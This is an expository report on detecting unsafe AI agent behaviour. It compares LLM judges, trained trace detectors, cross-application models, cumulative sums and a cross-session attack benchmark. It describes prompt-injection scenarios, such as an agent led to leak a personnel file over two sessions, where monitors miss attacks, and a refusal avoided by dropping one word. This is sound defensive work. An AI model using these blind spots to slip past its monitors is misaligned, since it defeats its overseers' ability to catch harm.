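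Thorough judging uses many tokens (pieces of words). In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine every action in simulated office tasks. It detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs, with a false positive rate of 11.8%, and used 47,800 tokens per run. At that rate, the invented company's 1,000 daily sessions would use about 48 million tokens. A lightweight filter that chose which actions to check cut token use by 69%, but the share of unsafe runs detected fell to 72.8%.

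That 81.5% includes refusals, which the researchers counted as detections. The model provider's safeguards rejected some requests, mostly because the trace contained harmful material. Without these refusals, recall could be as low as 64.2%. The provider refused one request because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. A company should have a person review each refusal, since the wording may have triggered it rather than the agent's behaviour.

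### Judges trained on faulty traces

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to detect a fault and identify the step where it began. They started from successful traces in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They altered one step in each trace, then had a language model write the rest as if the error had happened. Because they knew which step they had altered, they needed no human labels.

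The method produced three kinds of fault:

- task failures, caused by bad reasoning or a wrong action;
- wasted effort, such as loops and detours;
- carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished.

An agent that invents a purchase order because it can't find one would belong to the last group.

The complete set contained 63,484 traces, half of them normal. On held-out traces, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. The paper gives no false positive rate, but with equal numbers of normal and faulty traces, these figures mean that roughly one verdict in six was wrong. TrajAD scored 53.8% on a stricter test that required it to identify the exact step and give a roughly matching description of the error, compared with 5.5% for the same model before training.

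When the researchers left the physical tasks out of the training data, TrajAD detected faults in them almost as well as before (a macro-F1 of 83.1% instead of 83.8%), but its score for locating the faults fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This is better transfer than Jiao and Anderson saw, perhaps because the same procedure had created the faults in every field. A less welcome explanation is that TrajAD may have partly learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the later steps of the faulty traces.

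Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a security model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces in OpenTelemetry format. Its score on 70 multiple-choice security questions rose from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| | "Malicious" | "Suspicious" | "Benign" |
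|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 normal traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The reported false positive rate is 66.7% (ten of 15 normal traces). With so few traces, the true rate could be from about 38% to 88%. The model labelled no trace benign, so every trace would raise an alert if "suspicious" counted as one. One false alarm came from a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which is similar to the administrative agent's routine work.

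Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks, for teaching the model to classify any series of actions as a threat. A new prompt that described most business workflows as harmless and included worked examples didn't change the results at all. Del Rosario concludes that prompts can't correct such a bias. One prompt and 30 traces are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the test shows that a model trained extensively on security data can still be useless as a monitor.

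### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Labels needed | Cost per session | Speed | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | Text of normal sessions | None to train | Very low, mostly for embeddings | Under 1 ms for the forest | One odd step among normal ones |
| Trajectory Guard | Tasks and steps of normal sessions | Only to set the threshold | Low | 32 ms with a graphics processor, 161 ms without | Harmful actions that suit the task |
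| Zavrak's classifiers | Arguments and responses, normal and attacked | Many | Low, mostly for embeddings | No timings, and only after the session ends | One changed argument, new kinds of attack |
| TrajAD | Whole traces, normal and faulty | Many, but made automatically | One run of a small language model per check | No timings; similar-sized guards took 53 to 215 ms | Attacks unlike the inserted errors |
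| Untrained language-model judge | Task and whole trace | None | Up to about 48,000 tokens | About 0.6 to 10 seconds | Side effects, false claims in replies |

For the administrative agent, an untrained judge that checks every step currently looks like the best way to examine content, provided the company can afford it and tests it on its own normal sessions. The judge needs no examples of past attacks. If the company uses Zavrak's approach instead, a person or a fixed rule has to hold risky payments, because that detector produces a score only after the agent has finished.

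### The privacy price

All these methods require the company to let a monitor read mail, payments and perhaps personnel files. The argument for allowing this is that metadata alone is a weak basis for detection. Its AUROC of 0.640 isn't far above guessing, and a forged account number or a pasted personnel file is visible only in the content. Zavrak acknowledges that metadata may be all a company can use where privacy rules forbid reading the content.

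The argument against scoring content is that the monitor creates another copy of the company's most sensitive text. Security staff could see salaries and sick notes that they aren't allowed to open in the document store, and an attacker who broke into the monitor would get everything in one place. The text also includes messages from suppliers and job applicants who never agreed to this monitoring. If the judge runs on an outside provider's computers, the provider receives the text too.

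The company can limit the exposure by computing embeddings at the gateway and discarding the text. But embeddings preserve meaning, so they aren't anonymous, and a reviewer can't read one to find out why a session scored high. A judge needs the text itself, but Mohammadi ran one on a single workstation, so the text need not leave the company's premises. Prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential, so Liu and colleagues designed their monitor, TraceAegis, to work without them.

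It makes sense to decide field by field how to check content. The invented company could check account numbers against supplier records and store only whether they match. It could let a local judge read messages to outsiders, where a leak would do the most harm, and keep only fingerprints of personnel files. The monitor could not then detect that the agent had typed the wrong salary into a file, but the head of personnel might reasonably prefer that risk to having every file read.

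## Joining several applications in one model

A monitor can detect that an agent mailed a personnel file to an outsider even if the monitor never reads the file. It only needs data showing that the agent opened a personnel file and wrote to an outsider in the same session, and that these two actions almost never occur together. No single application's log contains that data.

### Two ordinary actions, one rare combination

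Suppose the invented company has a baseline of 20,000 sessions, or 20 days of the administrative agent's work. The agent opens a personnel file in 10% of sessions. In 5% of sessions, it mails a bank, a job applicant or someone else outside the company who isn't a supplier.

| What happens in the session | Share of sessions | How often | Rarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a personnel file | 10% | 100 a day | 3.3 bits |
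| The agent mails an outsider who isn't a supplier | 5% | 50 a day | 4.3 bits |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 5 a day | 7.6 bits |
| Both, in the actual baseline | 0.005% | 1 in 20 days | 14.3 bits |

A detector using only the document store's log would have to flag every session that opens a personnel file to catch the bad one, producing 100 alerts a day. A detector using only the mail log would have to raise 50.

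If the two actions were independent, meaning that one made the other neither more nor less likely, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of sessions would contain both, or 100 of the 20,000. The baseline contains one such session, so the combination is 100 times rarer than it would be if the actions were independent. One session is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could be as high as one in 3,600 sessions, but that would still be 18 times lower than 0.5%.

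The separate baseline for staff-records tasks would also catch this session, because it uses the type of task, which the mail log doesn't contain.

A combination can also be normal when its parts are rare. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's bank details in two sessions a day, and company procedure requires it to notify the finance manager in team chat each time. Separate detectors for the two applications might flag both actions because they are rare. A detector that covers both applications can learn that the two actions normally occur together and raise an alert when the agent changes the details without posting the notice.

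### Pooling the alerts of separate detectors

The simplest design runs one detector per application and sends all the alerts to one queue. The team that knows an application best can build its detector, and personnel data can stay in the document store. If the accounting log fails, the other three detectors keep working. The design works well when an agent's behaviour is extreme within one application, such as accessing 60 personnel files in an afternoon.

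However, the false alarms add up. If a detector wrongly flags a share *a* of normal sessions, a normal session gets past it with probability 1 − *a*. If the detectors' errors are independent, the session gets past all *k* of them with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the pooled false positive rate is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If four detectors each flag 1% of normal sessions and their errors are independent, together they flag 3.9%, or 39 false alarms a day at the invented company. Twenty such detectors, say five for each application, flag 18%, or about 180 a day. To keep the total at 1%, each of the four could flag only 0.25% of normal sessions, and each of the twenty only 0.05%, but they would then miss more bad sessions. Real detectors' errors are rarely independent. The total for four detectors would be 1% if they always made their errors on the same sessions and 4% if they never did.

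None of these detectors would flag the bad session. The company could loosen each detector to flag 10% of normal sessions, and raise an alert only when at least two of the four flag the same session. This would catch the bad session, since opening a personnel file and mailing an outsider are both unusual enough to be flagged at that setting. But if the detectors' errors are independent, it would also flag about 5.2% of normal sessions, or 52 a day.

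Pooled alerts are also hard to interpret if nobody connects them. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* describes a common mistake: keeping a threat detector's findings separate from the logs of how agents work together, which leaves investigators without context. At a minimum, the queue should group alerts by session, so that a reviewer who opens the alert about the mail also sees the one about the personnel file.

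### Combining the scores

Alerts don't distinguish a session that just misses the threshold in all four applications from one that is ordinary in all four. The second design therefore combines the detectors' scores. To make the scores comparable, it converts each one into a p-value, the share of normal sessions that score at least as high.

Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines *k* p-values into one number:

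*T* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

*Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses this method to merge several detectors of unfamiliar data. The p-values of normal data fall evenly between 0 and 1. If they are also independent, *T* follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. For four scores, the combined p-value has a simple form. If *P* is the product of the four p-values and *L* = −ln *P*, it is

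*P* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6)

Suppose a session has a p-value of 0.05 in each of the four applications. Then *P* is 0.00000625, *L* is about 12, and the combined p-value is about 0.0023. In any given application, 50 normal sessions a day would have a p-value of 0.05 or lower, but only two or three would have a combined p-value as low as this session's.

That result depends on the four scores being independent. If they always move together, perhaps because they all rise with session length, the other three add no information to the first, and the combined p-value for four scores at 0.05 is still 0.05. A company that used Fisher's formula anyway, with an alert threshold of 0.0023, would get 50 false alarms a day instead of the expected two or so.

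Brown's approximation adjusts the distribution for correlated scores, but *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence* (2020) shows that it can still produce more false alarms than it should. Simes's method sorts the *k* p-values, multiplies the *i*-th smallest by *k*/*i*, and takes the lowest result. Its drawback is that four equally odd applications count as no stronger evidence than one, since four p-values of 0.05 give a result of 0.05. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) finds that Simes's method and the Cauchy combination are the only methods in two broad classes that work equally well for independent scores and for scores that always move together.

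For a company with plenty of normal sessions, it is easier to calculate *T* for each of them and compare a new session's *T* with those values. This accounts for the correlation without a formula, as long as the correlation doesn't change.

The choice of method also affects which sessions stand out. According to *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017), Fisher's and Tippett's methods respond most to the smallest p-value, and Pearson's to the largest. Tippett's method uses only the smallest, which makes it equivalent to pooling alerts. If one application has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other three have 0.5, Tippett's method gives a combined p-value of 0.0004. Fisher's gives 0.0039 because it also takes the three unremarkable p-values into account. Fisher's method suits misbehaviour that looks slightly odd in every application.

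Combining the separate scores would not make the bad session stand out. Its p-values are 0.10 for the document store, 0.05 for mail, and perhaps 0.5 for each of the other two applications. Fisher's method combines them into 0.10, so about 100 normal sessions a day would look at least as suspicious. The separate scores measure how rare each action is, but not that the agent doesn't normally do both in one session, and no formula for combining them can recover that information.

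### Which ways of combining work best

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several ways of combining warnings in a simulated company with 200 people, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The simulation contains no AI agents. The table gives each method's recall with at most ten false alarms a day.

| How the method combines warnings about one person, device or service | Recall |
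|---|---|
| Adds them up | 2% |
| Treats each as a separate chance of an attack ("noisy-OR") | 10% |
| Uses only the strongest | 16% |
| Noisy-OR, with less weight for warnings that fire often | 49% |

Noisy-OR updates a risk between 0 and 1 with each new warning:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

Two warnings with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give a combined risk of 0.7, which is Canale's alert threshold. In the best version in the table, a warning's weight is its score divided by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires per day. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.73 for a rule that fires once a day and 0.2 for one that fires 30 times. The risk also halves every six hours, so older warnings count for less.

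This version did well on attacks that were slightly unusual in several places. Canale planted sets of three weak anomalies, spaced a few hours apart, on one person or service. This version detected 70% of the sets, compared with 25% for rules that match single events. A model trained on labelled attacks to combine the warnings did better than this version on a separate test, with a recall of 59% compared with 45%, but few companies have enough confirmed incidents to train such a model.

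Even the best version in the table would miss the administrative agent's bad session. If one rule fires for each personnel file and another for each message to an outsider, the first fires about 100 times a day and the second about 50. With scores of 0.8, their weights shrink to 0.07 and 0.13, and the combined risk is only 0.20.

### One model for all the events

The third design puts the events of all four applications into one sequence and learns which actions go together. It can use a Markov model, an isolation forest or an autoencoder. Of the three designs, only this one can learn that the agent keeps personnel files separate from outside mail.

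A joint model needs more data than separate models do. If each of four applications has ten kinds of action, there are 40 kinds in all, and the joint model has to learn 40 × 40 = 1,600 ordered pairs. Four separate models have to learn only the 400 pairs that stay within one application, 10 × 10 = 100 each. The other 1,200 pairs cross from one application to another. If the joint model considers three actions at a time, there are 64,000 possible sequences.

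Most of the 1,200 crossing pairs will be rare or absent in the baseline, and many will be legitimate. According to Cho and colleagues' formula, the company needs about 83 days to record 200 legitimate transitions with 95% confidence if the rarest occurs in one session in 10,000. A monitor that raised an alert for every unfamiliar pair would produce false alarms throughout that time.

A Markov model of neighbouring actions is also a poor fit for the bad session, because the agent entered the new address between opening the file and mailing it, so those two actions are not adjacent. The joint model should therefore count how often one action follows another at any later point in the session. It can then compare that count with the number expected if the actions were independent.

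The data needed for this comparison depends on how common the two actions are:

| How often each action occurs | Both together, if independent | Sessions before their absence means much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% of sessions | 1 in 200 | 600 (less than a day) |
| 1% each | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 (a month) |
| 0.1% each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 (over eight years) |

The last column follows from the rule of three. After 600 sessions in which a personnel file and an outside message never appear together, the company can be 95% confident that the pair is rarer than independence predicts. It could never collect enough sessions to test a pair of very rare actions, but each of those actions already gets a high score in its own application. The joint model adds the most for pairs of common actions, which do have enough data.

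Some applications also produce much stronger signals than others. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Insight-LLM*, note that strong sources can overshadow weak ones when a model learns from several at once. If the document store records 50 events per session and team chat records one, a model that treats every event equally will mostly learn how agents use the document store. The company can reduce this imbalance by giving each application the same total weight.

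### Fewer categories and more agents

Grouping actions into types makes the data less sparse. If the company sorts the 40 actions into read, write, send, pay and delete, there are only 25 ordered pairs, and each has on average 64 times as many examples. But these types are too broad to distinguish the bad session, because the agent reads something and then sends something in almost every session.

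The types should therefore also distinguish what kind of data the agent handled and where it went. With eight types, including "read personnel data" and "send outside", there are 64 pairs, and the bad session contains one of the rarest. This approach has part of the same weakness as fixed rules, because somebody has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, which weights events in a similar way. Like the MAScope system of Wei and colleagues, it joins agents' own records with events from the operating system. AScope scores each sensitive item in an event, such as a password or personal data, and adds up the scores. It then multiplies the sum by a weight for the type of operation and raises the result if the data goes to an untrusted destination. It adds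 up the event scores along each path, giving older events less weight, and passes the highest-scoring paths to a language model. The model checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, and whether anything gained privileges it shouldn't have.

The company can also pool the records of a peer group. Ten administrative agents with the same role produce as many records in three days as one does in a month.

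### Following the data

The one baseline session that contained both actions may have been harmless. Perhaps the agent opened a personnel file to check a start date and then wrote to a hotel about a room. In the bad session, the agent sent out the file itself, and a data-flow link records this difference.

These links turn a session into a graph whose nodes are the tool calls. In the bad session, the new address connects the incoming message to the change in the personnel record, and the matching file fingerprint connects the personnel file to the outgoing mail. The first link is routine, but the second doesn't occur in any of the 20,000 sessions. Counting links instead of pairs would also spare reviewers from checking the harmless hotel session.

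Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal, draws these links separately for each argument. A payment's amount might come from an invoice, for example, and its account number from the supplier list. If the system can't find the source of a value, it treats the value as if an attacker had supplied it. It also counts how many untrusted sources in a row led to a value. This count, called the depth, is one for an address copied from an email and two for an address copied from a web page that the email linked to.

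Links between calls are harder to find when the agent doesn't report them. Zavrak's detector infers them by matching text. It links two calls if the later call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of the earlier response or any of that response's first five words that is longer than four characters. It skips responses of more than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches.

This rule would probably miss the bad session, because a personnel file is likely to be longer than 1,000 characters. It can also create false links, since a response that begins with "Invoice" matches any later call containing that word. These weaknesses may be one reason the graph added little to Zavrak's detectors.

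*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a more thorough method, NeuroTaint, which follows content through the agent's context, tool calls and memory. If the agent saves a text and retrieves it later, NeuroTaint still has a record of where it came from. In a test of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a later action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier method of controlling information flow. NeuroTaint's developers built the benchmark themselves because they knew of no existing one, so the result needs confirmation on other data. The system reports that data moved, and a person decides whether that was harmful.

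A company can also work out beforehand which tools could pass data to each other. *AgentRaft* (2026) describes a system that compares the outputs and inputs of an agent's tools, has a language model check the plausible matches, and draws a graph of all possible data flows. This could remove many of the 1,200 crossing pairs because, for example, a calendar date can't serve as an account number. It helps less with tools that accept free text, such as email, because the body of an email can contain almost anything.

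### Missing logs, new applications and wrong identities

A joint model depends on every source it learned from. If the document store stops logging, the record of the bad session contains only an incoming message, an outgoing message and a post in team chat, which looks ordinary. The monitor should therefore mark the document store's log as missing instead of counting zero personnel files, and the company should rescore the affected sessions once it recovers the log.

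Detection depends far more on some data sources than on others. When Canale removed the records of running programs and their network connections, the recall of rarity-weighted noisy-OR fell from 72% to 28%. Removing traces, metrics and the log of calls between services had no measurable effect, although these made up 14% of all events. A company could run the same test to find which logs it most needs to protect.

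Adding an application also creates pairs of actions that have no history. If the invented company adds a travel-booking system with ten kinds of action, the model gains 900 new ordered pairs on top of the existing 1,600, and it might flag every session that books a trip. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) reports that nearly all published log detectors do well on one type of log or in one organisation but fail on new log sources.

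A detector that gives less weight to frequent warnings has the opposite weakness. In Canale's simulation, people began installing 300 harmless new programs a day, so "first time anyone has run this program" became a common warning and lost its weight. Recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. While an application is new, it makes sense to give it a separate detector and to describe its actions to the joint model only by type. Booking a trip is then recorded as "pay", a type of action for which the model already has examples.

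Wrong identities can also undo the benefit of joining records. Without the list that matched devices to their owners, Canale's system treated a person and their laptop as two suspects. Recall barely changed, but false alarms rose from 31 to 51 a day. The error could be worse for the administrative agent, because a monitor that treated it as two agents would miss the bad session.

### Does joining the sources improve detection?

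The most direct recent evidence comes from Canale's simulation, which compared two versions of a detector. One collected warnings separately for each person, device or service. The other also added 40% of each warning's weight to everything linked to the person, device or service concerned, such as a device's owner or a program a person had started. Both versions used the same warnings and were limited to ten false alarms a day.

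| Attacks | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| 238 attacks visible in one layer of the company's systems | 63% | 66% |
| 121 attacks that crossed two or more layers | 62% | 81% |

As expected, the gain appears in attacks that cross from one part of the company to another. But the version without links already combines warnings from many logs, so the test measures the value of the links, not of having several sources. Canale acknowledges that the simulation also favours linking, because every system keeps logs and every identity table is complete. Without the limit on false alarms, the linked version found 97% of the attacks used to tune the rules, but only 30% of those Canale wrote afterwards.

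An AI agent would need a different graph. Canale's detector doesn't pass warnings through any point with more than 150 neighbours, because shared services would otherwise spread them everywhere. The administrative agent deals with hundreds of suppliers and employees, so it would soon exceed that limit and the detector would stop passing warnings through it. The invented company could avoid this by making each of the agent's sessions a separate point.

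Older research on dishonest employees has dealt with the same question. In *Multi-Domain Information Fusion for Insider Threat Detection*, Eldardiry, Bart and colleagues combined several kinds of work records to find, among others, insiders who try to behave like a group they don't belong to. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* describes a system that covered about 5,500 users, used over 100 features in seven categories, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.979 on two months of real data. This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how well one category would have done alone.

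Many later studies use the CERT datasets, synthetic office logs that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has released since 2013. The logs cover logins, email, web browsing, files and removable drives, and some scenarios leave traces in several of them. In one, an employee browses job websites, contacts a competitor, and then copies data to a thumb drive before leaving the company. In another, an employee logs in to a colleague's computer, looks for interesting files and emails them home.

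In *ADSAGE*, Garchery and Granitzer (2020) ran separate detectors on the login, email and web logs. Several of the detectors caught different scenarios, and Garchery and Granitzer suggested combining them. This supports using several sources, though pooling the detectors' alerts might be enough to get the benefit without a joint model.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. On one CERT dataset, its system identified dishonest employees with an F1 of 0.675 using all its evidence, 0.671 without email, and 0.500 with email alone. The other evidence was therefore much more useful than email, and adding email to it made almost no difference.

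Canale also tested on the same CERT dataset, which has 70 cases of insider misconduct, and combining warnings there detected slightly fewer cases. With ten false alarms a day, baselines that raised an alert for each unusual event detected 53% of the cases, compared with 46% for Noisy-OR and 47% for a version with links between people and devices. This may be because many of these insiders do something conspicuous in a single log, such as using a removable drive for the first time. Combining warnings helps little in such cases and can rank a clear signal lower.

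No published test appears to run the same detector on an AI agent's records from one application and then from several. The closest is the evaluation of AScope by Cai and colleagues. They staged ten attacks on teams of agents, each with about 2,000 log entries, and marked the 72 agents, processes, files and network addresses involved. AScope found 55 of them and wrongly named two others, for an F1 of 0.85. When the same language model received the raw logs without the graph that links them, its F1 was 0.22. The model had several kinds of records in both cases, so the result shows that linking records makes them easier to use, but not that adding more sources improves detection. The evaluation also covered only ten scenarios and did not measure false alarms on ordinary work.

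Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on 645 traces from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks that include planted instructions meant to mislead them. These traces contain no operating-system events, the second kind of record AScope was designed to use. AScope and a simpler check, which asks a language model whether the agent is still following the user's request, each found 284 of the 288 successful attacks. But AScope flagged 23% of the other traces, compared with 10% for the simpler check. Those traces contained planted instructions that had failed, so a company might still want to know about some of them. Even so, AScope had no advantage over the simpler check without operating-system events.

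The invented company could run the missing comparison on its own agent. It would stage bad sessions in a copy of its four applications and score them with one detector, first using only the mail records, then only the document store's, and finally all four logs. If it tuned each version to produce the same number of false alarms a day, the difference in recall would show how much joining the records improves detection.

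## Detecting patterns spread over many sessions

A detector that covers all four applications can still miss the theft of a personnel file if it examines each session separately. Suppose a planted instruction on Monday makes the administrative agent copy the file into a folder of supplier documents, and a message on Tuesday asks the agent to send a supplier everything in that folder. The agent sends nothing outside the company on Monday, and Tuesday's session looks like ordinary supplier work.

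Slow changes cause a different problem, because each session looks almost normal. Suppose the agent begins to read slightly more background than its tasks need, which raises its anomaly scores by an average of half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve and the alert threshold is three standard deviations above the normal average, the chance of an alert rises only from 0.13% to 0.62% per session. The first alert takes 161 sessions on average, and a reviewer who opens it sees one slightly odd session instead of a trend.

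### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, for quality control in factories. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. After each session, the monitor updates a single number:

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The session's anomaly score, *x*, is measured in standard deviations above the normal average, and *k* is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each session. Normal scores average zero, so *S* tends to fall by *k* per normal session. *S* has a floor at zero because a long quiet period would otherwise push it far below zero and delay the alarm for later misbehaviour.

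If every score is 0.5, with *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5, *S* grows by 0.25 per session and reaches 5 after 20 sessions, about half an hour at the invented company.

Real scores vary from session to session, so the delay varies too. The software company SAS publishes tables of average delays for independent scores that follow a bell curve. In those tables, the average delay for this example is 17 sessions, a little under 20 because the floor at zero cuts off some of the chance dips. The next table shows other thresholds, again with *k* = 0.25 and scores that run 0.5 above normal.

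| Threshold *h* | Average delay | Normal sessions per false alarm | False alarms a day at 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 sessions | 77 | 13 |
| 5 | 17 sessions | 142 | 7 |
| 8 | 29 sessions | 737 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 37 sessions | 2,072 | 0.5 |

A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer but detection somewhat slower. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold. Going from 8 to 10 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and adds only eight sessions to the delay. If the pattern continues, a threshold of 20 would give the invented company one false alarm in about 300 days, with a delay of 77 sessions, or less than two hours. For an agent that runs five sessions a day, the same delay would be more than two weeks.

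These figures are optimistic because real scores aren't independent. At the end of the month, hundreds of sessions in a row may score slightly high for a good reason, and *S* will climb just as it would for misbehaviour. The company should therefore run the calculation over several past months of normal sessions, in their original order, and count the alarms.

A cumulative sum detects small shifts in behaviour faster than a single-session alert but large, abrupt ones more slowly, so it makes sense to run both. A single-session alert at three standard deviations and a cumulative sum with *h* = 8 each give about one false alarm per 740 sessions. At these settings, the cumulative sum takes 29 sessions on average to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 161 for the single-session alert. For a shift of four standard deviations, the cumulative sum takes 2.7 sessions on average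 and the single-session alert 1.2.

The usual choice for *k* is half the smallest shift worth detecting. If scores rise by exactly *k*, *S* has no tendency to grow or shrink, and with *h* = 10 an alarm takes 125 sessions on average. Smaller shifts take longer to detect. The company also needs to measure *x* against a fixed, approved baseline, because a rolling baseline absorbs slow changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated agent that turned bad over 800 steps. A second sum can track falling scores, for example when the agent gradually stops checking purchase orders, but it doubles the number of false alarms.

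### What a cumulative sum can and can't find

An alarm shows that the stream of scores has changed, but not that any particular session was harmful. Xie notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that the cause could be the model, its tools, the incoming requests or the feedback from users. The last session at which *S* was zero is a good estimate of when the change began, so a reviewer can start there.

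*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no detector can get below a certain delay for a given false alarm rate, and that the cumulative sum approaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. But a better score can matter more than adding scores up. In the paper's detector for the point at which a language model starts making things up, accumulation contributed only about a quarter of the reduction in delay, and most of the rest came from a better score for each piece of text.

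In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied cumulative sums to the steps within single agent runs. In 1,002 runs with inserted faults, a detector that accumulated evidence caught more faults than one that judged each step separately. Its lead was 9 percentage points when three or fewer steps remained after the fault, and 40 points when at least nine remained. The accumulating detector also contained a neural network with its own memory, so the lead can't be attributed to the cumulative sum alone. Every detector that scored how surprising each step was still missed slow drift away from the agent's goal.

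Adding up scores across sessions doesn't help if the scores don't respond to the problem. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three older models keep track of things like budgets and stock over 100-turn conversations. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, but the consistency and logical coherence of the answers fell far less, and the wording of repeated answers became more alike. A monitor that tracked these signs would have detected little wrong. Monday's and Tuesday's sessions may likewise both have normal scores, so the monitor has to store some information about what happened in each to connect them.

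### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests how well a language model detects attacks that extend over several sessions. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, contains 26 attack scenarios and 28 benign ones, all synthetic. Each scenario includes an agent's role, such as customer support or software operations, the explicit limits on that role, and a log of the messages the agent receives. In one attack, an operations agent is asked what data it can reach, then to read and summarise a configuration file, and finally to send the summary to an outside address.

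Of the 28 benign scenarios, half are routine work. The other half are difficult because they resemble attacks. For example, a long series of harmless approvals ends with one more request for approval.

Azarafrooz compared three ways of presenting the log to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- one session at a time, with an alarm if any session looks bad;
- the whole log at once, in order of time;
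- a memory of up to 50 of the most telling messages.

The monitor selects which messages to store by comparing each one with the agent's role. A language model first writes example sentences that comply with the role's limits, and the monitor computes their embeddings. It stores a new message only if the message's embedding lies farther from the centre of the example embeddings than 90% of them do. When the memory is full, the monitor merges two entries that lie close together, preferring entries it scored as very unusual. Claude then reads the stored messages, starting with the most unusual.

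The results on the first test set were as follows.

| What the model reads | Attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms, 14 routine scenarios | False alarms, 14 difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 3 (21%) | 9 (64%) |
| Whole log | 23 | 0 | 7 (50%) |
| Memory of 50 messages | 25 | 0 | 3 (21%) |

On a second set, with attacks reworded to look routine, the three readers caught 14, 13 and 19.

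Reading one session at a time caught every attack on the first set, so each of those attacks had at least one session that looked bad by itself. But it also raised false alarms. A benign scenario had roughly 17 sessions, so wrongly flagging 1.4% of sessions would be enough to produce false alarms in three of 14 scenarios.

The memory did better than the whole log on detection alone, but Azarafrooz's overall score puts the whole log ahead on both sets, at 0.868 to 0.775 on the first and 0.720 to 0.690 on the second. 30% of that score rewards a memory whose contents stay in the same order, because the model can then reuse earlier computation. The whole-log reader has no memory and automatically gets full marks for this part.

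### Why more context did not simply help

The model caught fewer attacks when it was given the whole log, even though the whole log contains everything the other two readers see. All the logs fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and even the largest filled only 15% of it.

Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution. In an average attack scenario, about four of 24 sessions contain part of the attack, and the rest are routine. A model that has to give one verdict on the whole log may see ordinary work with a few oddities. On the second set, the model caught six attacks only when it read the sessions separately and five only when it read the whole log, so the extra context did help with some attacks.

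Şenol's experiment is consistent with this. The models were 52 to 59 percentage points more accurate when they received a short, correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation. However, the full conversation also contained the models' own earlier mistakes, and a monitor's summary may not always be correct.

CSTM-Bench doesn't establish that dilution was the cause, because Azarafrooz didn't test this directly by varying the amount of routine traffic around the same attack. The 50-message limit can't explain the memory's advantage either, since the attack logs had only 22 to 40 messages and the memory never filled up. The advantage must come from leaving out ordinary messages, putting the unusual ones first, or giving the memory reader different instructions. Azarafrooz lists the effect of those instructions as an open question.

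The sample is also small. With 14 difficult scenarios, the memory reader's underlying false alarm rate on such cases could be anywhere from 8% to 48%, and the whole-log reader's from 27% to 73%. On the second set, the memory reader caught seven attacks that the whole-log reader missed, and the whole-log reader caught one that the memory reader missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Every reader used one model family, Anthropic's Claude, and Azarafrooz didn't try to optimise any of the instructions. Azarafrooz also works for Intrinsec AI, whose monitoring plugin uses a similar memory, so the company has an interest in the outcome.

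A simpler reason not to rely on the whole log is its length. Sessions in CSTM-Bench average about 2,000 tokens, and at that length the invented company's log would fill a million-token context window in half a day, so some kind of selection is unavoidable.

### What to remember

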